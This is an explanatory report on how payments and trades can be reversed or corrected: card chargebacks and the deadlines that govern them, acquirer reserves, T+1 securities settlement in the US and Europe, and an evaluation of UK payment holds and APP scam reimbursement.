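If a thief had bought the desk with her debit card, Regulation E would give her strong protection. She would have 60 days from the first statement showing the payment to report it. The bank would then have 10 business days to investigate, or 20 if the account is new. America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E* quotes the rule that lets a bank take up to 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime. For debit card purchases, the limit is 90 days. She can spend the credit while the bank investigates. The bank may withhold up to $50 of the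 credit if it has reason to believe the payment was unauthorized, according to *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks. She would therefore have at least $350 of the $400 back within about two weeks.

If a bank concludes that a customer made a disputed purchase herself, it can take back her provisional credit after telling her in writing and offering her the documents it relied on. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that bank examiners have found institutions that took longer than 10 business days to investigate and gave provisional credit late or not at all.

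British credit card customers have a broader right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card lender liable along with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, but the customer need not have paid the whole price by card. A customer who put a £50 deposit for a £300 desk on her credit card and paid the rest in cash can claim the full £300 from the lender. She can also claim other losses that the seller would have owed her, and in England and Wales she normally has six years to do so. She can claim even if the seller has gone out of business or the lender cannot recover the money. Section 75 does not cover debit cards, so British customers who use them have to rely on chargebacks.

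### How long a payment stays open

A customer cannot know that goods are missing until they are due, and card networks' dispute deadlines allow for this. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, a notice on rule changes in 2021, gives the issuer 120 days from the last date the customer expected to receive the goods, but no more than 540 days after Visa processed the payment. Chargeflow lists the same two limits for 2026. Mastercard also commonly allows 120 days, and up to 540 for some types of claim.

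If a shop gave no delivery date, Visa requires the card issuer to wait 15 days after the purchase before disputing it for the customer, according to *Services Not Provided or Merchandise Not Received 13.1*, the software company Quavo's copy of the rule. The wait gives a slow parcel time to arrive.

After the issuer files a dispute over undelivered goods, Visa (2017) allows 30 days for the shop's side to respond, 30 for the issuer to challenge the response, 30 for a reply and 10 to request a ruling, or 100 days in total. If the customer had bought the desk with a Visa card, the issuer could have filed as late as July 14, and the case might not have reached Visa for a ruling until October 22. The shop would then have waited more than seven months after the early March sale to learn whether it could keep the money. For a holiday booked a year ahead, the wait could exceed a year and a half.

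A card network's deadline for chargebacks can fall after the customer's legal right to dispute a charge has expired. An American who notices in July that a desk on her March bill never came has probably missed the 60-day limit for disputing it under Regulation Z. Her bank can still file a chargeback, but the billing-error rules no longer require it to refund her.

A long dispute window makes sense only if the customer needs the time. After merchant failures during the COVID-19 pandemic caused a surge of disputes, Visa shortened the window for gift cards that one shop sells for another. The shop selling the card had nothing left to deliver once it handed over the card, but it could still face a chargeback if the other business later failed.

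### Who pays if the shop has gone

A chargeback works even when the shop has spent the money, because the acquirer has promised the network that it will pay. Mastercard automatically debits the acquirer, which must then collect from the shop. If the shop is bankrupt or was fraudulent from the start, the acquirer bears the loss. Every card sale therefore exposes the acquirer to credit risk until the shop delivers the goods.

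Acquirers protect themselves much as other lenders do. They check a shop before accepting it, and they can hold back part of its income. They can delay payouts by waiting some days before passing on the money from each sale, or keep a rolling reserve, which is a share of each sale held for a fixed time and then released. The terms depend on the contract and on how risky the acquirer considers the business.

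Suppose the desk shop sells $100,000 a month and its acquirer keeps 10 percent of each month's sales for six months. Without fees or disputes, the reserve works as follows.

| Month | Kept from new sales | Released from old sales | Paid to the shop | Reserve at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 6 | $10,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
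| 7 and after | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |

From the seventh month, the shop receives as much as it sells, but $60,000 of its money stays in the reserve for as long as it trades. If it has to borrow that sum at 10 percent a year, the reserve costs it $6,000 a year, or half a percent of its sales.

If the shop fails at the end of the eighth month without having delivered any of that month's desks, and its customers dispute all $100,000, the acquirer has $60,000 in reserve and loses the other $40,000. If the acquirer also pays out a week late, it still holds about $21,000 of the shop's money, and its loss falls to about $19,000. It would lose far more if the shop had taken three months of orders in advance, which is why acquirers worry about travel companies and other businesses that take payment long before they deliver.

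The length of the reserve matters as much as its size. A six-month reserve is long enough for a desk due two weeks after the sale, because the 120-day chargeback window closes 134 days after the sale. But if a customer books a holiday eight months ahead, the acquirer would release the reserve two months before the trip.

A reserve is a hold on the payee's money, like the Korean exchanges' withdrawal delay, and it affects honest shops as well as dishonest ones. But a shop knows the terms before it makes a sale and can allow for them in its prices, while a person whose bank freezes an unexpected transfer has had no chance to plan for the hold.

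With an instant transfer, no one on the receiving side promises to repay a cheated payer, as the acquirer does with a card payment. The payee's bank agrees only to credit the account, and it has usually kept no reserve for repaying payers. A rule can still assign the loss to a bank, as Britain's reimbursement rules do for many deceived payers. But adding card-style reversal to instant transfers would require someone to vouch for every payee, which is practical for a shop that pays a fee on each sale but much less so for someone selling a single sofa.

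### Volumes and costs

Most of the widely quoted figures on disputes come from companies that sell ways to prevent them. In an April 2026 announcement of new dispute services, Visa reported 106 million disputes in 2025, up 35 percent from 2019. The increase is weak evidence that customers have become more likely to dispute a purchase, because people also make more card payments than in 2019.

Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025, since updated) forecasts 286 million chargebacks across all cards in 2026, worth $36.9 billion, and 359 million in 2029. The forecasts come from Mastercard's work with the research firm Datos Insights. The 2026 figures imply an average of $129 per chargeback, but the highest averages in the same article are $110 for a country (the United States) and $120 for an industry (travel). Different samples may explain the gap, but the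 totals are best treated as rough.

A chargeback costs a merchant an average of $82 in internal work and $46 in outside fees, on top of the lost sale and goods, according to Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026). Escalent's research arm, Javelin, surveyed 200 American online and subscription merchants and 100 card issuers in September 2025 for the study, which Mastercard sponsored. All the merchants had at least $100 million in yearly revenue, so the averages may not apply to small shops.

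If the figures are even roughly right, many merchants should not contest chargebacks. Mastercard puts the average disputed subscription charge at $69, so a merchant that spends $82 of staff time contesting each one loses money even if it wins every case. Contesting the chargeback on the $400 desk is worthwhile if the shop has good records, but merchants will often not contest a dishonest customer's claims if she keeps them small.

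The issuer's costs are much lower. Mastercard estimates that an American bank spends about $9 to $10 to process a dispute. A refund can also win the bank business. In Javelin's survey, 76 percent of issuers said that cardholders used their cards more after winning a dispute that did not involve fraud. When the chargeback succeeds, somebody else pays for the refund. An American bank deciding whether to release a suspicious check may bear the loss itself, so it has more reason than a card issuer to question the customer's story. One issuer in five did not track how often each customer disputed purchases, mostly to avoid inconveniencing customers.

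Javelin found that customers won almost 90 percent of disputes. Merchants leave many claims unanswered, so this does not show that 90 percent of the claims were valid.

### False and mistaken claims

The payments industry calls it "friendly fraud" when a cardholder disputes a legitimate purchase. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on the definition. Mastercard reserves the term for customers who know the purchase was theirs. Javelin also includes those who honestly fail to recognize it, for example because the name on the statement differs from the shop's name. The distinction matters because clearer statements would prevent only the honest mistakes.

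TechRadar's *Businesses globally set to lose USD15 billion in 2025* (2025) presents a $15 billion forecast by Datos Insights as the cost of customers who lie to win refunds. That is about 45 percent of the $33.8 billion in chargebacks that Datos expected that year. But according to Mastercard's article, the 45 percent share covers both false claims by cardholders and purchases by thieves using stolen cards. If the $15 billion was calculated from that share, as the arithmetic suggests, it includes many chargebacks from real victims. The share also comes from a survey of 863 banks and larger merchants in four countries, according to The Fintech Times' *Chargebacks Have a Bad Reputation for a Reason*, and merchants often cannot tell whether a customer is lying.

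Mistaken disputes appear to be common. Mastercard reports that 48 percent of consumers have at some time disputed a legitimate charge by accident. Many such cases would end quickly if the customer spoke to the merchant, but three-quarters of customers go straight to their bank. Javelin found that merchants resolved 75 percent of complaints when customers came to them first, usually by answering a question. It concludes that chargebacks and requests for information could fall by 50 to 60 percent if every customer did this. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because fraud victims have no reason to contact the merchant, and the merchant could not persuade them to drop their claims if they did.

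To encourage a settlement, Mastercard gives the shop 72 hours to resolve the matter with the customer before the chargeback goes ahead, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*. This is long enough to refund an obvious mistake, though a small shop that closes for the weekend may miss the deadline.

A merchant that contests a false claim has to connect the purchase to the cardholder. Useful evidence includes a login from the same internet address as an earlier, undisputed purchase by the cardholder, and delivery to the same home. Shops that let customers check out as guests have fewer such records. A delivery record alone would help the desk shop answer a claim that nothing arrived, but it would not prove that the cardholder placed the order.

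Networks also penalize merchants with too many disputes. Visa planned to lower its "excessive" threshold from 2.2 to 1.5 percent in April 2026, according to The Paypers. The threshold pushes acquirers to drop fraudulent merchants, which protects customers before anyone files a claim. It also gives an honest merchant near the threshold a reason to refund a customer it believes is lying, if a quick refund would prevent a dispute.

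### Purchases that a chargeback cannot undo

Chargebacks suit cases where a thief used the card or the seller did not deliver what it promised. They could therefore have helped many victims of purchase scams if those victims had paid by card, since their claims would have been ordinary disputes over undelivered goods.

They offer much less to someone who authorized a purchase and received it. Suppose a scammer persuades a man to buy $400 of bitcoin by card from a genuine exchange and then send the bitcoin on. The exchange delivered exactly what he ordered, so it can defeat a claim of non-delivery, and he cannot truthfully say that he did not authorize the payment. The fraud took place in the next transfer, which the card network does not control. (Whether a cardholder authorized a purchase is harder to decide when an AI agent made it.)

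The same limit applies when there is no fraud. During the pandemic, Visa's *Dispute Frequently Asked Questions to Help Clients Through COVID-19* (2020) told banks that they could not claim non-delivery when government restrictions prevented a customer from using a hotel room or concert ticket that the merchant could still provide. The merchant had not failed to supply the purchase, though the customer might be entitled to a refund under the merchant's cancellation terms.

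## Faster securities settlement and the time left to correct errors

Securities markets have been shortening settlement times while payment regulators in Britain and Asia have been adding delays. American share trades usually took five business days to settle until a 1993 rule cut this to three. Regulators cut it to two in 2017, and since May 28, 2024, most trades have settled in one business day (T+1).

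When a bank holds a suspicious transfer, the money stays with the payer, but while a share trade waits to settle, either side could go bankrupt before paying or delivering. The wait also gives both sides time to find mistakes, so shortening it reduces the risk from bankruptcy but may increase the risk that errors are not caught before settlement.

### What an unsettled trade can cost

If the seller fails, the buyer has to find the same shares elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price, and if the buyer fails, the seller may have to sell for less. In the United States, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) takes on this risk for most share trades by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. NSCC, part of the industry-owned Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), requires brokers to post collateral in case one of them fails.

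Suppose that every day a broker's customers buy $10 million more of a stock than they sell, and the broker fails after the market closes on Tuesday. NSCC must pay for the unsettled shares and sell them at whatever price it can get. The last row of the table assumes that the stock's daily returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percent, so the stock falls by more than 4.65 percent on about one day in 100.

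| | T+2 | T+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases still unsettled | $20 million (Monday's and Tuesday's) | $10 million (Tuesday's) |
| NSCC's loss if it sells the shares for 5% less than the customers paid | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Collateral that covers a one-day fall on 99 days in 100 | $930,000 | $465,000 |

The SEC (2023), which wrote the T+1 rule, also points out that prices have less time to move before settlement. If daily returns are independent, the variance of a stock's return doubles over two days, so a standard deviation of 2 percent over one day becomes about 2.8 percent over two.

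In practice, the collateral fell by less than half. The fund that holds it averaged $9.8 billion after the change, down 23 percent from $12.8 billion over the previous three months, according to DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024), written with two trade associations. One likely reason is that a broker's purchases on one day and sales on the next partly cancel out, so two days of trades carry less than twice the risk of one. If a broker's net positions on successive days were unrelated, removing a day would cut its exposure by about 29 percent. The fund also changes with trading volumes and volatility, so T+1 may not account for the whole drop.

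Smaller collateral demands matter most in a crisis, when NSCC may ask brokers for more cash just as cash becomes scarce. An SEC press release links the rule to staff recommendations after the "meme stock" episode of 2021, when trading in a few popular shares surged. Firms were unlikely to make the change without a rule, because each gains little from speeding up its own systems until the firms it trades with do the same.

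### Where a mistake comes to light

A-Team Insight, a trade publication, outlines the steps that large investors' trades go through before settlement. Suppose an investment manager buys 100,000 shares at $50, intending 60,000 for Fund A and 40,000 for Fund B.

| Step | What happens | A mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | The manager tells the broker how to divide the shares. | Quantity: the manager types 4,000 for Fund B, and the total comes to only 64,000. |
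| Confirmation | The broker sends back the details of each fund's purchase. | The manager can now see any detail the broker recorded wrongly. |
| Affirmation | The manager, or a bank acting for the fund, checks the details and agrees to them. | Price or account: the broker has recorded $50.50, or has put Fund A's shares under another client. |
| Delivery | Clearing agents check that the shares and credit are there, and the depository exchanges shares for cash. | Shares or money that are missing, or settlement details that do not match. |

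A mistake by the manager is harder to catch. If the manager allocates Fund A's shares to Fund C, the broker will confirm that allocation, and it will match the manager's own records. Only someone who knows what the manager intended can see that the account is wrong.

Under T+2, the cutoff for affirmation was 11:30 a.m. on the day after the trade. It is now 9 p.m. on the day of the trade, so the time between the 4 p.m. market close and the cutoff has fallen from 19.5 hours to 5. DTCC advised managers to finish allocating by 7 p.m., which leaves three hours for allocation and two for confirmation and affirmation. In London, the old cutoff was usually 4:30 p.m. and the new one is 2 a.m. Staff there used to have most of a working day to query a price, but now they have to automate the check, work at night or rely on someone in another time zone.

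Missing the cutoff does not cancel a trade, but it makes late delivery more likely. The SEC requires brokers to have agreements or procedures aimed at completing affirmation by the end of the trade date.

### The American move

In January 2024, four months before the move to T+1 settlement, firms affirmed only 73 percent of trades by 9 p.m., according to DTCC (2024). On May 29, the first day that T+1 trades settled, they affirmed 94.55 percent. That day was an unusually hard test, because Friday's trades under the old schedule and Tuesday's under the new one settled together.

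Many firms had expected more trades to fail under faster settlement, meaning that the shares or cash would not arrive on time. *Failed Wall Street trades rate roughly stable under faster settlement* (Mandl, 2024) reports a survey forecast of a rise from 2.9 to 4.1 percent. DTCC (2024) reported a rate of 1.90 percent on May 29 for trades that NSCC nets, compared with a May average of 2.01 percent under T+2. The survey's starting rate was higher than DTCC's, so it evidently measured fails differently, and it is better to compare the expected increase of about 40 percent with the small decrease that occurred.

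The table adds later figures, including those in DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026). The last row covers trades that the two sides settle directly through DTCC's depository.

| | May 2024, under T+2 | May 29, 2024 | July 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed by 9 p.m. | 88.39% | 94.55% | Nearly 95% | 94.80% |
| Fails, NSCC | 2.01% | 1.90% | 2.12% | 2.14% |
| Fails, depository | 3.24% or 2.83% | 2.92% | 3.31% | 3.01% |

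DTCC has published two different depository fail rates for May 2024. Fails had fallen slightly by 2026 compared with one rate and risen slightly compared with the other, but either way they came nowhere near the forecast. Most of the improvement in affirmation came before the deadline, as firms prepared for it.

On April 7, 2025, NSCC processed a record 545 million transactions, a third more than its previous peak in January 2021. Fail rates stayed in line with those under T+2, according to FX News Group's *DTCC processes record volumes across services amid market volatility* (2025).

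Affirmation is slower than average when only the custodian (the bank that holds the fund's assets) affirms the trade. In April 2026, 80 percent of these trades met the 9 p.m. cutoff, compared with 98 percent for prime brokers, which serve hedge funds. Custodians had affirmed 91 percent by midnight, so more than half of their late trades missed the cutoff by three hours or less.

### What fail rates miss

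A trade that puts shares in the wrong fund can still settle on time. Suppose Fund C receives Fund A's 60,000 shares on Wednesday, and DTCC's figures include the trade among those successfully affirmed and settled. By the time the manager discovers the mistake on Thursday, the price has risen from $50 to $52, and Fund A has missed a gain of $120,000. The manager has to move the shares or buy new ones, and may have to make up the difference itself.

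A firm that affirms trades without checking them carefully can improve both of DTCC's measures, at least for a while. The SEC acknowledged that T+1 would leave one less day to resolve errors, but fail rates cannot show whether more trades now settle with errors. A better test would compare how many trades firms had to correct after settlement, and what the corrections cost, before and after May 2024.

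Fail rates don't include what firms spend to avoid failed settlements. *T+1 shift sees out-of-hours human resourcing costs spike*, a WatersTechnology report on a survey about six months after the move to T+1, reports an increase of up to 20 percent in the cost of staff outside normal hours. A third of the firms surveyed said the move had gone better than they expected.

Foreign investors have an additional problem because a standard currency trade still takes two days to settle. A British fund that buys American shares on Tuesday needs dollars on Wednesday, but dollars ordered on Tuesday in the usual way arrive on Thursday. The fund can buy dollars in advance, borrow them for a day or arrange a faster currency trade. *US settlement revamp creates new risks in US$6.5trn FX market* (Rega-Jones, 2023) describes this problem. Foreigners held about $25 trillion of American stocks and bonds at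 the time. The SEC could not estimate how many share purchases depend on a currency trade.

Some investors now settle their currency trades sooner. *Beyond settlement*, from the bank messaging network Swift, reports that the share of investment firms' dollar trades settling the same or next day rose from 26 percent in 2023 to 34 percent after the move. There were also fears that funds would miss the 6 p.m. deadline of CLS, a service that exchanges both currencies together so that neither side pays without being paid. CLS's volumes held steady in the first weeks, but trades that pay for American shares may be too small a part of its business for a shift to show in the total.

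Funds that lend out their shares now have less time to get them back when they sell. PostTrade 360's *Automation and data quality of mission critical concern post T+1* explains that they have to recall loaned shares by 11:59 p.m. on the trade date, rather than 3 p.m. the next day. DTCC describes the new time as a recommended practice, since each lending agreement sets its own binding deadline. The paper that PostTrade 360 covers warns that the earlier deadline could reduce the number of shares available to borrow. Short sellers would be affected first, because they need to find shares to borrow before they sell.

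No one seems to have added up these costs since the change. Before the change, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that they would total more than $31 billion a year, according to Global Trading's *T+1 Could Cost Industry $31 Billion Per Year*. That forecast was probably too high because it included the cost of additional settlement failures, which did not appear in DTCC's figures. The costs of financing and currency trades may still be substantial. Some investors may have avoided these costs by not trading, an option the SEC suggested for firms that could not deliver bonds in time.

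### Cancelling a trade at an absurd price

Exchanges deal with obviously wrong prices before trades settle. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets out the rule for off-exchange trades, and the exchanges have similar rules. An official compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. Outside normal trading hours, the official can cancel a trade if the difference is at least 20 percent for a share priced up to $25, 10 percent for one priced above $25 and up to $50, or 6 percent for one priced above $50. If a share last sold for $40, an evening sale at $35.90 qualifies for cancellation, but one at $36.50 normally stands.

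During normal hours, automatic price bands prevent most such trades, so there are far fewer to cancel. In a Federal Register filing (2022), the exchange NYSE Arca proposed making its cancellation rule permanent while limiting reviews during the main trading session. The bands can fail too. Markets Media describes a morning when the New York Stock Exchange opened some stocks without their usual auctions. The first trades took place before any bands were in force, and the exchange later voided some of them.

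Mistaken trades need to be cancelled quickly because a buyer may resell the shares within seconds, and cancelling the first trade then leaves the buyer owing shares to someone else. FINRA's officials generally act within 30 minutes of learning about a trade, and no later than the start of trading the next day. Brokers also face deadlines. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Fine Broker-Dealer for Mishandling Erroneous Orders* describes a firm whose system kept re-entering a mistaken order until it was filled. The firm asked for relief after the 30-minute deadline, and the exchanges fined it for poor controls.

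These deadlines are so short that T+1 hardly affects them. It does affect a rarer case, in which traders misprice a security for several days because of the same seriously wrong information about its issuance. FINRA can cancel all the trades in the series that haven't reached their settlement date. If the mistake begins on Monday and is discovered on Tuesday afternoon, FINRA can cancel only Tuesday's trades under T+1, whereas under T+2 it could have cancelled Monday's as well.

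The rules also do little for a trader who buys 100,000 shares instead of 10,000 at the market price. Since the price is right, the trade stands, and the trader has to sell the extra 90,000 and accept any loss.

### Europe in October 2027

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland plan to move to T+1, which means settling trades one business day after they are made, on October 11, 2027. Starting December 7, 2026, EU firms must exchange allocations and confirmations faster and use international electronic standards by default. The last pieces of the framework appeared in mid-October 2026, according to *Shortening the settlement cycle to T+1 in the EU*, a page from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

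Firms' preparations for T+1 settlement lag behind the rules. ESMA's *Statement on T+1 preparations* (2026) found good awareness but uneven progress across national markets, sectors and firms. Asset Servicing Times' *Firms accelerate preparations for the T+1 transition next year, survey finds* reports that 83 percent of firms surveyed were preparing and 58 percent had a formal plan, more than double the share six months earlier. In Britain, Bank of England minutes show that securities lenders still had to work out how to handle recalls and tax, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Oct. 11, 2027, T+1 Start as Securities Lenders Address Gaps* (2026). Douglas (2026), who chairs the British taskforce for the move, warns in *The cost of failed settlement in a T+1 world* that unprepared firms risk more failed settlements and the resulting penalties.

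Firms can probably catch up late, judging by the United States, where they affirmed only 69 percent of trades by the evening cutoff in December 2023. But American firms dealt with one main depository and one currency. A European trade may involve several of each, and ESMA warns that a firm's own readiness is not enough if a client, custodian or depository further along the chain is late.

Europe's move to one-day settlement should remove one cost that the American change created. A dealer who buys shares in Paris and sells the matching American certificates on the same day currently has to deliver the certificates a day before the Paris shares arrive. The dealer may borrow for that day and pass on the cost through a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Currency trades will still take two days to settle, a mismatch that will also affect American funds buying in Europe.

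### Should trades settle the same day?

Settling on the trade date (T+0) would end the overnight exposure and the need for most of the collateral held against it. The SEC accepts that settling faster than T+1 could eventually bring considerable further benefits, and some of the investors who wrote to it wanted to skip T+1.

The main difficulty with instant settlement is that it gives up netting. Like Faster Payments, NSCC settles only net amounts, which cuts the total that changes hands by about 98 percent. In the second quarter of 2022, it cleared an average of $2.191 trillion a day, leaving roughly $44 billion to settle. Suppose a dealer buys $10 million of shares in the morning and sells $9.9 million in the afternoon. With netting, the dealer pays $100,000. If each trade settled instantly, the dealer would need the full $10 million in the morning.

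Same-day settlement in a single evening batch could preserve netting, but it would leave only the few hours after the close for currency trades, recalls of loaned shares and the correction of errors. DTCC and the trade associations therefore consider T+0 premature and want other markets to reach T+1 first. Their members would pay for the new systems, which gives these groups a reason to stress the costs, but the netting problem exists whether or not they raise it. They also do not accept that voluntary same-day trades between a few firms would prove that T+0 can work for a whole market.

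Settling trades in an evening batch would leave some time to notice a wrong account. With instant settlement, a manager who meant to buy for Fund A but entered another fund's account would have to catch the mistake before placing the order or pay to correct it afterward.

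## Measuring whether payment holds work

The success of a payment hold is hard to measure because the loss it prevents never happens. Banks can count the payments they stop, but that count overstates how much money they save.

Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of £2,000 each, then releases 800 and refuses 200. It announces that it has stopped £400,000 of fraud. A researcher then follows every customer for a year and finds the following.

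| What happened | Payments |
|---|---|
| Released, and honest | 780 |
| Released, but later proved to be a scam | 20 |
| Refused, although honest | 50 |
| Refused as a scam, but the victim paid through another bank | 60 |
| Refused as a scam, and the victim kept the money | 90 |

The holds prevented 90 victims from losing a total of £180,000, less than half the bank's figure, and delayed 830 legitimate payments. Banks would have recovered some of the £180,000 if it had been sent. At the recent British recovery rate of 16 percent, the net saving was about £151,000.

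Evaluators of the UK's 2024 power to hold suspicious transfers for longer also need the date on which the bank resolved each case. Banks previously had until the end of the next business day, so evaluators should credit the power only with stopping scams that banks could not have stopped by then.

The records the FCA expects banks to keep would show that the bank in the example released 800 payments and refused 200. They would not distinguish the 50 honest customers it refused from the 150 victims, or show the 60 who paid elsewhere. Counting the frauds banks identify during the extra time, as the FCA has also suggested, would miss the 20 scams discovered after release.

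The Treasury collects no data on the power to delay payments, so Blake could not tell Parliament on June 11, 2026 how often banks had used it in 2025 or how many attempted frauds it had interrupted. The FCA, the responsible regulator, could find out from banks how often they used it, because it expects them to hand over their records on request. The number of frauds interrupted depends on what happened to the customers afterward.

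### How reimbursement affects the decision to hold

Frontier Economics describes the rules under which British payment firms have had to reimburse APP fraud victims since October 7, 2024. The victim's bank normally refunds her within five business days, or 35 if it needs more information, and collects half the cost from the payee's bank. It may deduct up to £100 and need not pay more than £85,000 per claim. It can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rules exclude payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

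Many large banks had already signed a voluntary code. In 2023, these banks returned 68 percent of the money their customers lost to APP scams, while other firms returned 17 percent. The payee's bank generally paid nothing under the code.

The new rules therefore changed different banks' incentives in different ways. Suppose a £1,000 payment looks suspicious, a review costs £35 and a hold would save the full amount. A bank that used to refund victims in full had a financial reason to review the payment if the chance of fraud was above 3.5 percent (£35 divided by £1,000). That threshold is now 7 percent, because the bank bears only half the loss. A bank that used to refund nothing had no direct financial reason to review the payment. Its threshold is now also 7 percent, as is the threshold for the payee's bank.

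A bank that looks only at its own costs may still hold too many small payments and take too little care over very large ones. If a scammer takes £200,000, the rules require each bank to pay at most £42,500, leaving the victim to bear £115,000. The rules don't require the bank to pay anything for a transfer to a crypto exchange, though some banks restrict those transfers anyway.

Six of the 12 firms outside the code reported introducing or changing payment delays since April 2023, compared with two of the 11 that had signed the code or reimbursed customers at similar rates. This is weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least this wide in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in eight if the code made no difference. Frontier Economics also had to classify the changes from firms' written answers.

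The interviews add a plausible explanation. One firm outside the code expected its annual losses to rise from a relatively small amount to £15 million or £20 million. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm built a system to hold flagged payments while staff investigated. It also added fraud models, warnings and checks on incoming money. Losses were about 50 percent below the forecast, but the forecast may have been too high, and the hold was only one of several changes.

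### What happened to scam losses

Frontier Economics obtained monthly data from 23 firms, using the payments regulator's legal powers, and interviewed 25 organizations. It estimated losses using data from 19 of the firms, which together carry 95 percent of Faster Payments. It dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only scams reported within six months, so that recent scams had as much time to surface as older ones. The scams it counted account for about 80 percent of the money lost.

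The evaluation compares April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025. It treats the nine months in between as a transition, because firms already knew the final rules and were preparing for them. The statistical model is

monthly losses = *a* + *b* × transition + *c* × after + summer adjustments + error

"Transition" equals 1 during those nine months and 0 otherwise, and "after" equals 1 from October 2024, so *c* measures the change since 2023, after allowing for the peak in losses each summer. Losses fell by an estimated £6.1 million a month, or 21 percent, which is £73 million a year. Moving the start of the transition by three months gives a fall of between £5.5 million and £7 million a month, and leaving out the summer adjustments gives £7.7 million.

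The model estimates the fall across the whole "after" period rather than the effect of any one policy. Banks gained the power to hold payments for longer on October 30, 2024, so they had it for 11 of the 12 months in that period. Britain also extended its name-checking service that October. Frontier Economics, which the regulator had commissioned to study mandatory reimbursement and published fraud figures, treated the delay law as background. Holds may have produced some of the £73 million or none of it. The effects of longer holds and mandatory reimbursement are also hard to separate in principle, because reimbursement gave banks a reason to use the holds.

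Frontier Economics argues that reimbursement was a major cause of the improvement because the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent, and some didn't cut theirs at all. This fits the incentives, but a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway, and some of the weaker firms were catching up on basic controls. On the other hand, fraud might have grown without the new rules, in which case the £73 million understates their effect.

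The number of scam payments did not fall as steadily. It averaged 39,600 a month in 2023 and 34,700 after October 2024, but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Low-value purchase scams account for much of the increase. Some firms also reported that after they tightened controls on large transfers, criminals told victims to send several smaller ones. The average scam involved 1.7 payments over the whole period and 2 in July 2025. An evaluation of holds should therefore add up all of a victim's scam payments, because a bank can stop more large payments while the same victims lose money in small ones.

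### Why reported losses rose

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose 19 percent in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. It dates each scam by when the bank closes the claim. If a woman pays into a false investment in March 2024, discovers the fraud in September 2025, and the bank closes her claim that year, UK Finance counts her loss in 2025. Frontier Economics would date the loss to March 2024, but leave it out of its main estimate because she took more than six months to report it. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to be discovered, so many of the claims in 2025 probably concern payments made before the new rules.

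Frontier Economics also grouped its data by the date of the claim. On that basis, claims were 20 percent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, close to the 21 percent increase in UK Finance's figures without investment scams. The similar increases suggest that both sources describe the same frauds. But slow investment claims cannot explain the whole increase, since UK Finance's figure rises even without them.

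Other slow frauds, such as romance scams, may explain part of the rest. The two figures also cover different periods. The 21 percent fall is an average over the year to September 2025, while the claims comparison covers only the second half of 2025, after scam payments had begun to rise again. The early gains may have started to fade. Repeating the evaluation with scams from late 2025 and 2026 would help show whether they have.

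### Recovered money and displaced fraud

In the first year of mandatory reimbursement, the payers' banks recovered 16 percent of the value of reimbursable claims from the payees' banks, and got back at least some of the money in 28 percent of cases. Large banks that had signed the old code recovered 19 percent by value, while small firms recovered 5 to 6 percent. This may be because large banks have better systems for spotting fraud and alerting the payee's bank. Frontier Economics had no recovery figures from before October 2024, so it could not say whether the rules helped.

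The recovery rate can fall even as protection improves. Suppose criminals obtain 100 payments of equal size and banks later recover 16 of them. If a hold had stopped 30 of those payments, including 10 of the 16 that banks recovered, banks would have recovered only 6 of the remaining 70. The recovery rate would have fallen from 16 percent to about 9 percent, but 36 victims would have their money instead of 16.

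Criminals can also respond to controls on one kind of payment by switching to another. The table gives Frontier Economics' figures for fraud outside the reimbursement rules.

| Fraud | 2023 | 2025 | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal transfers abroad | £21 million | £60 million | Losses had been steady from 2020 to 2023. |
| Transfers to crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million | Losses were rising before the final rules and dipped slightly once they took effect. |
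| Transfers between accounts at the same bank | Under 2,000 cases | Nearly 18,000 cases | Losses grew much less than the number of cases. |
| Unauthorized fraud | £709 million | £703 million | Card fraud rose by £44 million and remote banking fraud fell by £48 million. |

Transfers abroad are the strongest sign of displacement, because losses on them rose sharply only when domestic controls tightened. If the whole £39 million increase came from criminals switching to them, it would offset more than half of the £73 million fall in domestic losses. But the same controls may have stopped some fraudulent transfers abroad, in which case those losses would otherwise have risen even more. The crypto estimate is rougher because it is scaled up from 13 firms' reports. Many firms also count crypto scams in their domestic totals, so subtracting the estimate from the £73 million would count some losses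 twice.

### Did the benefits exceed the costs?

Frontier Economics estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention, claims and reporting because of the policies. Subtracting this from £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that take longer to report fell at the same rate, the benefit is £18 million higher. If the policies caused all the extra fraud abroad, it is £39 million lower. With both adjustments, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Where firms could not say how much of their spending was due to the policies, Frontier Economics assumed 50 percent for its low cost estimate and 80 percent for its high one.

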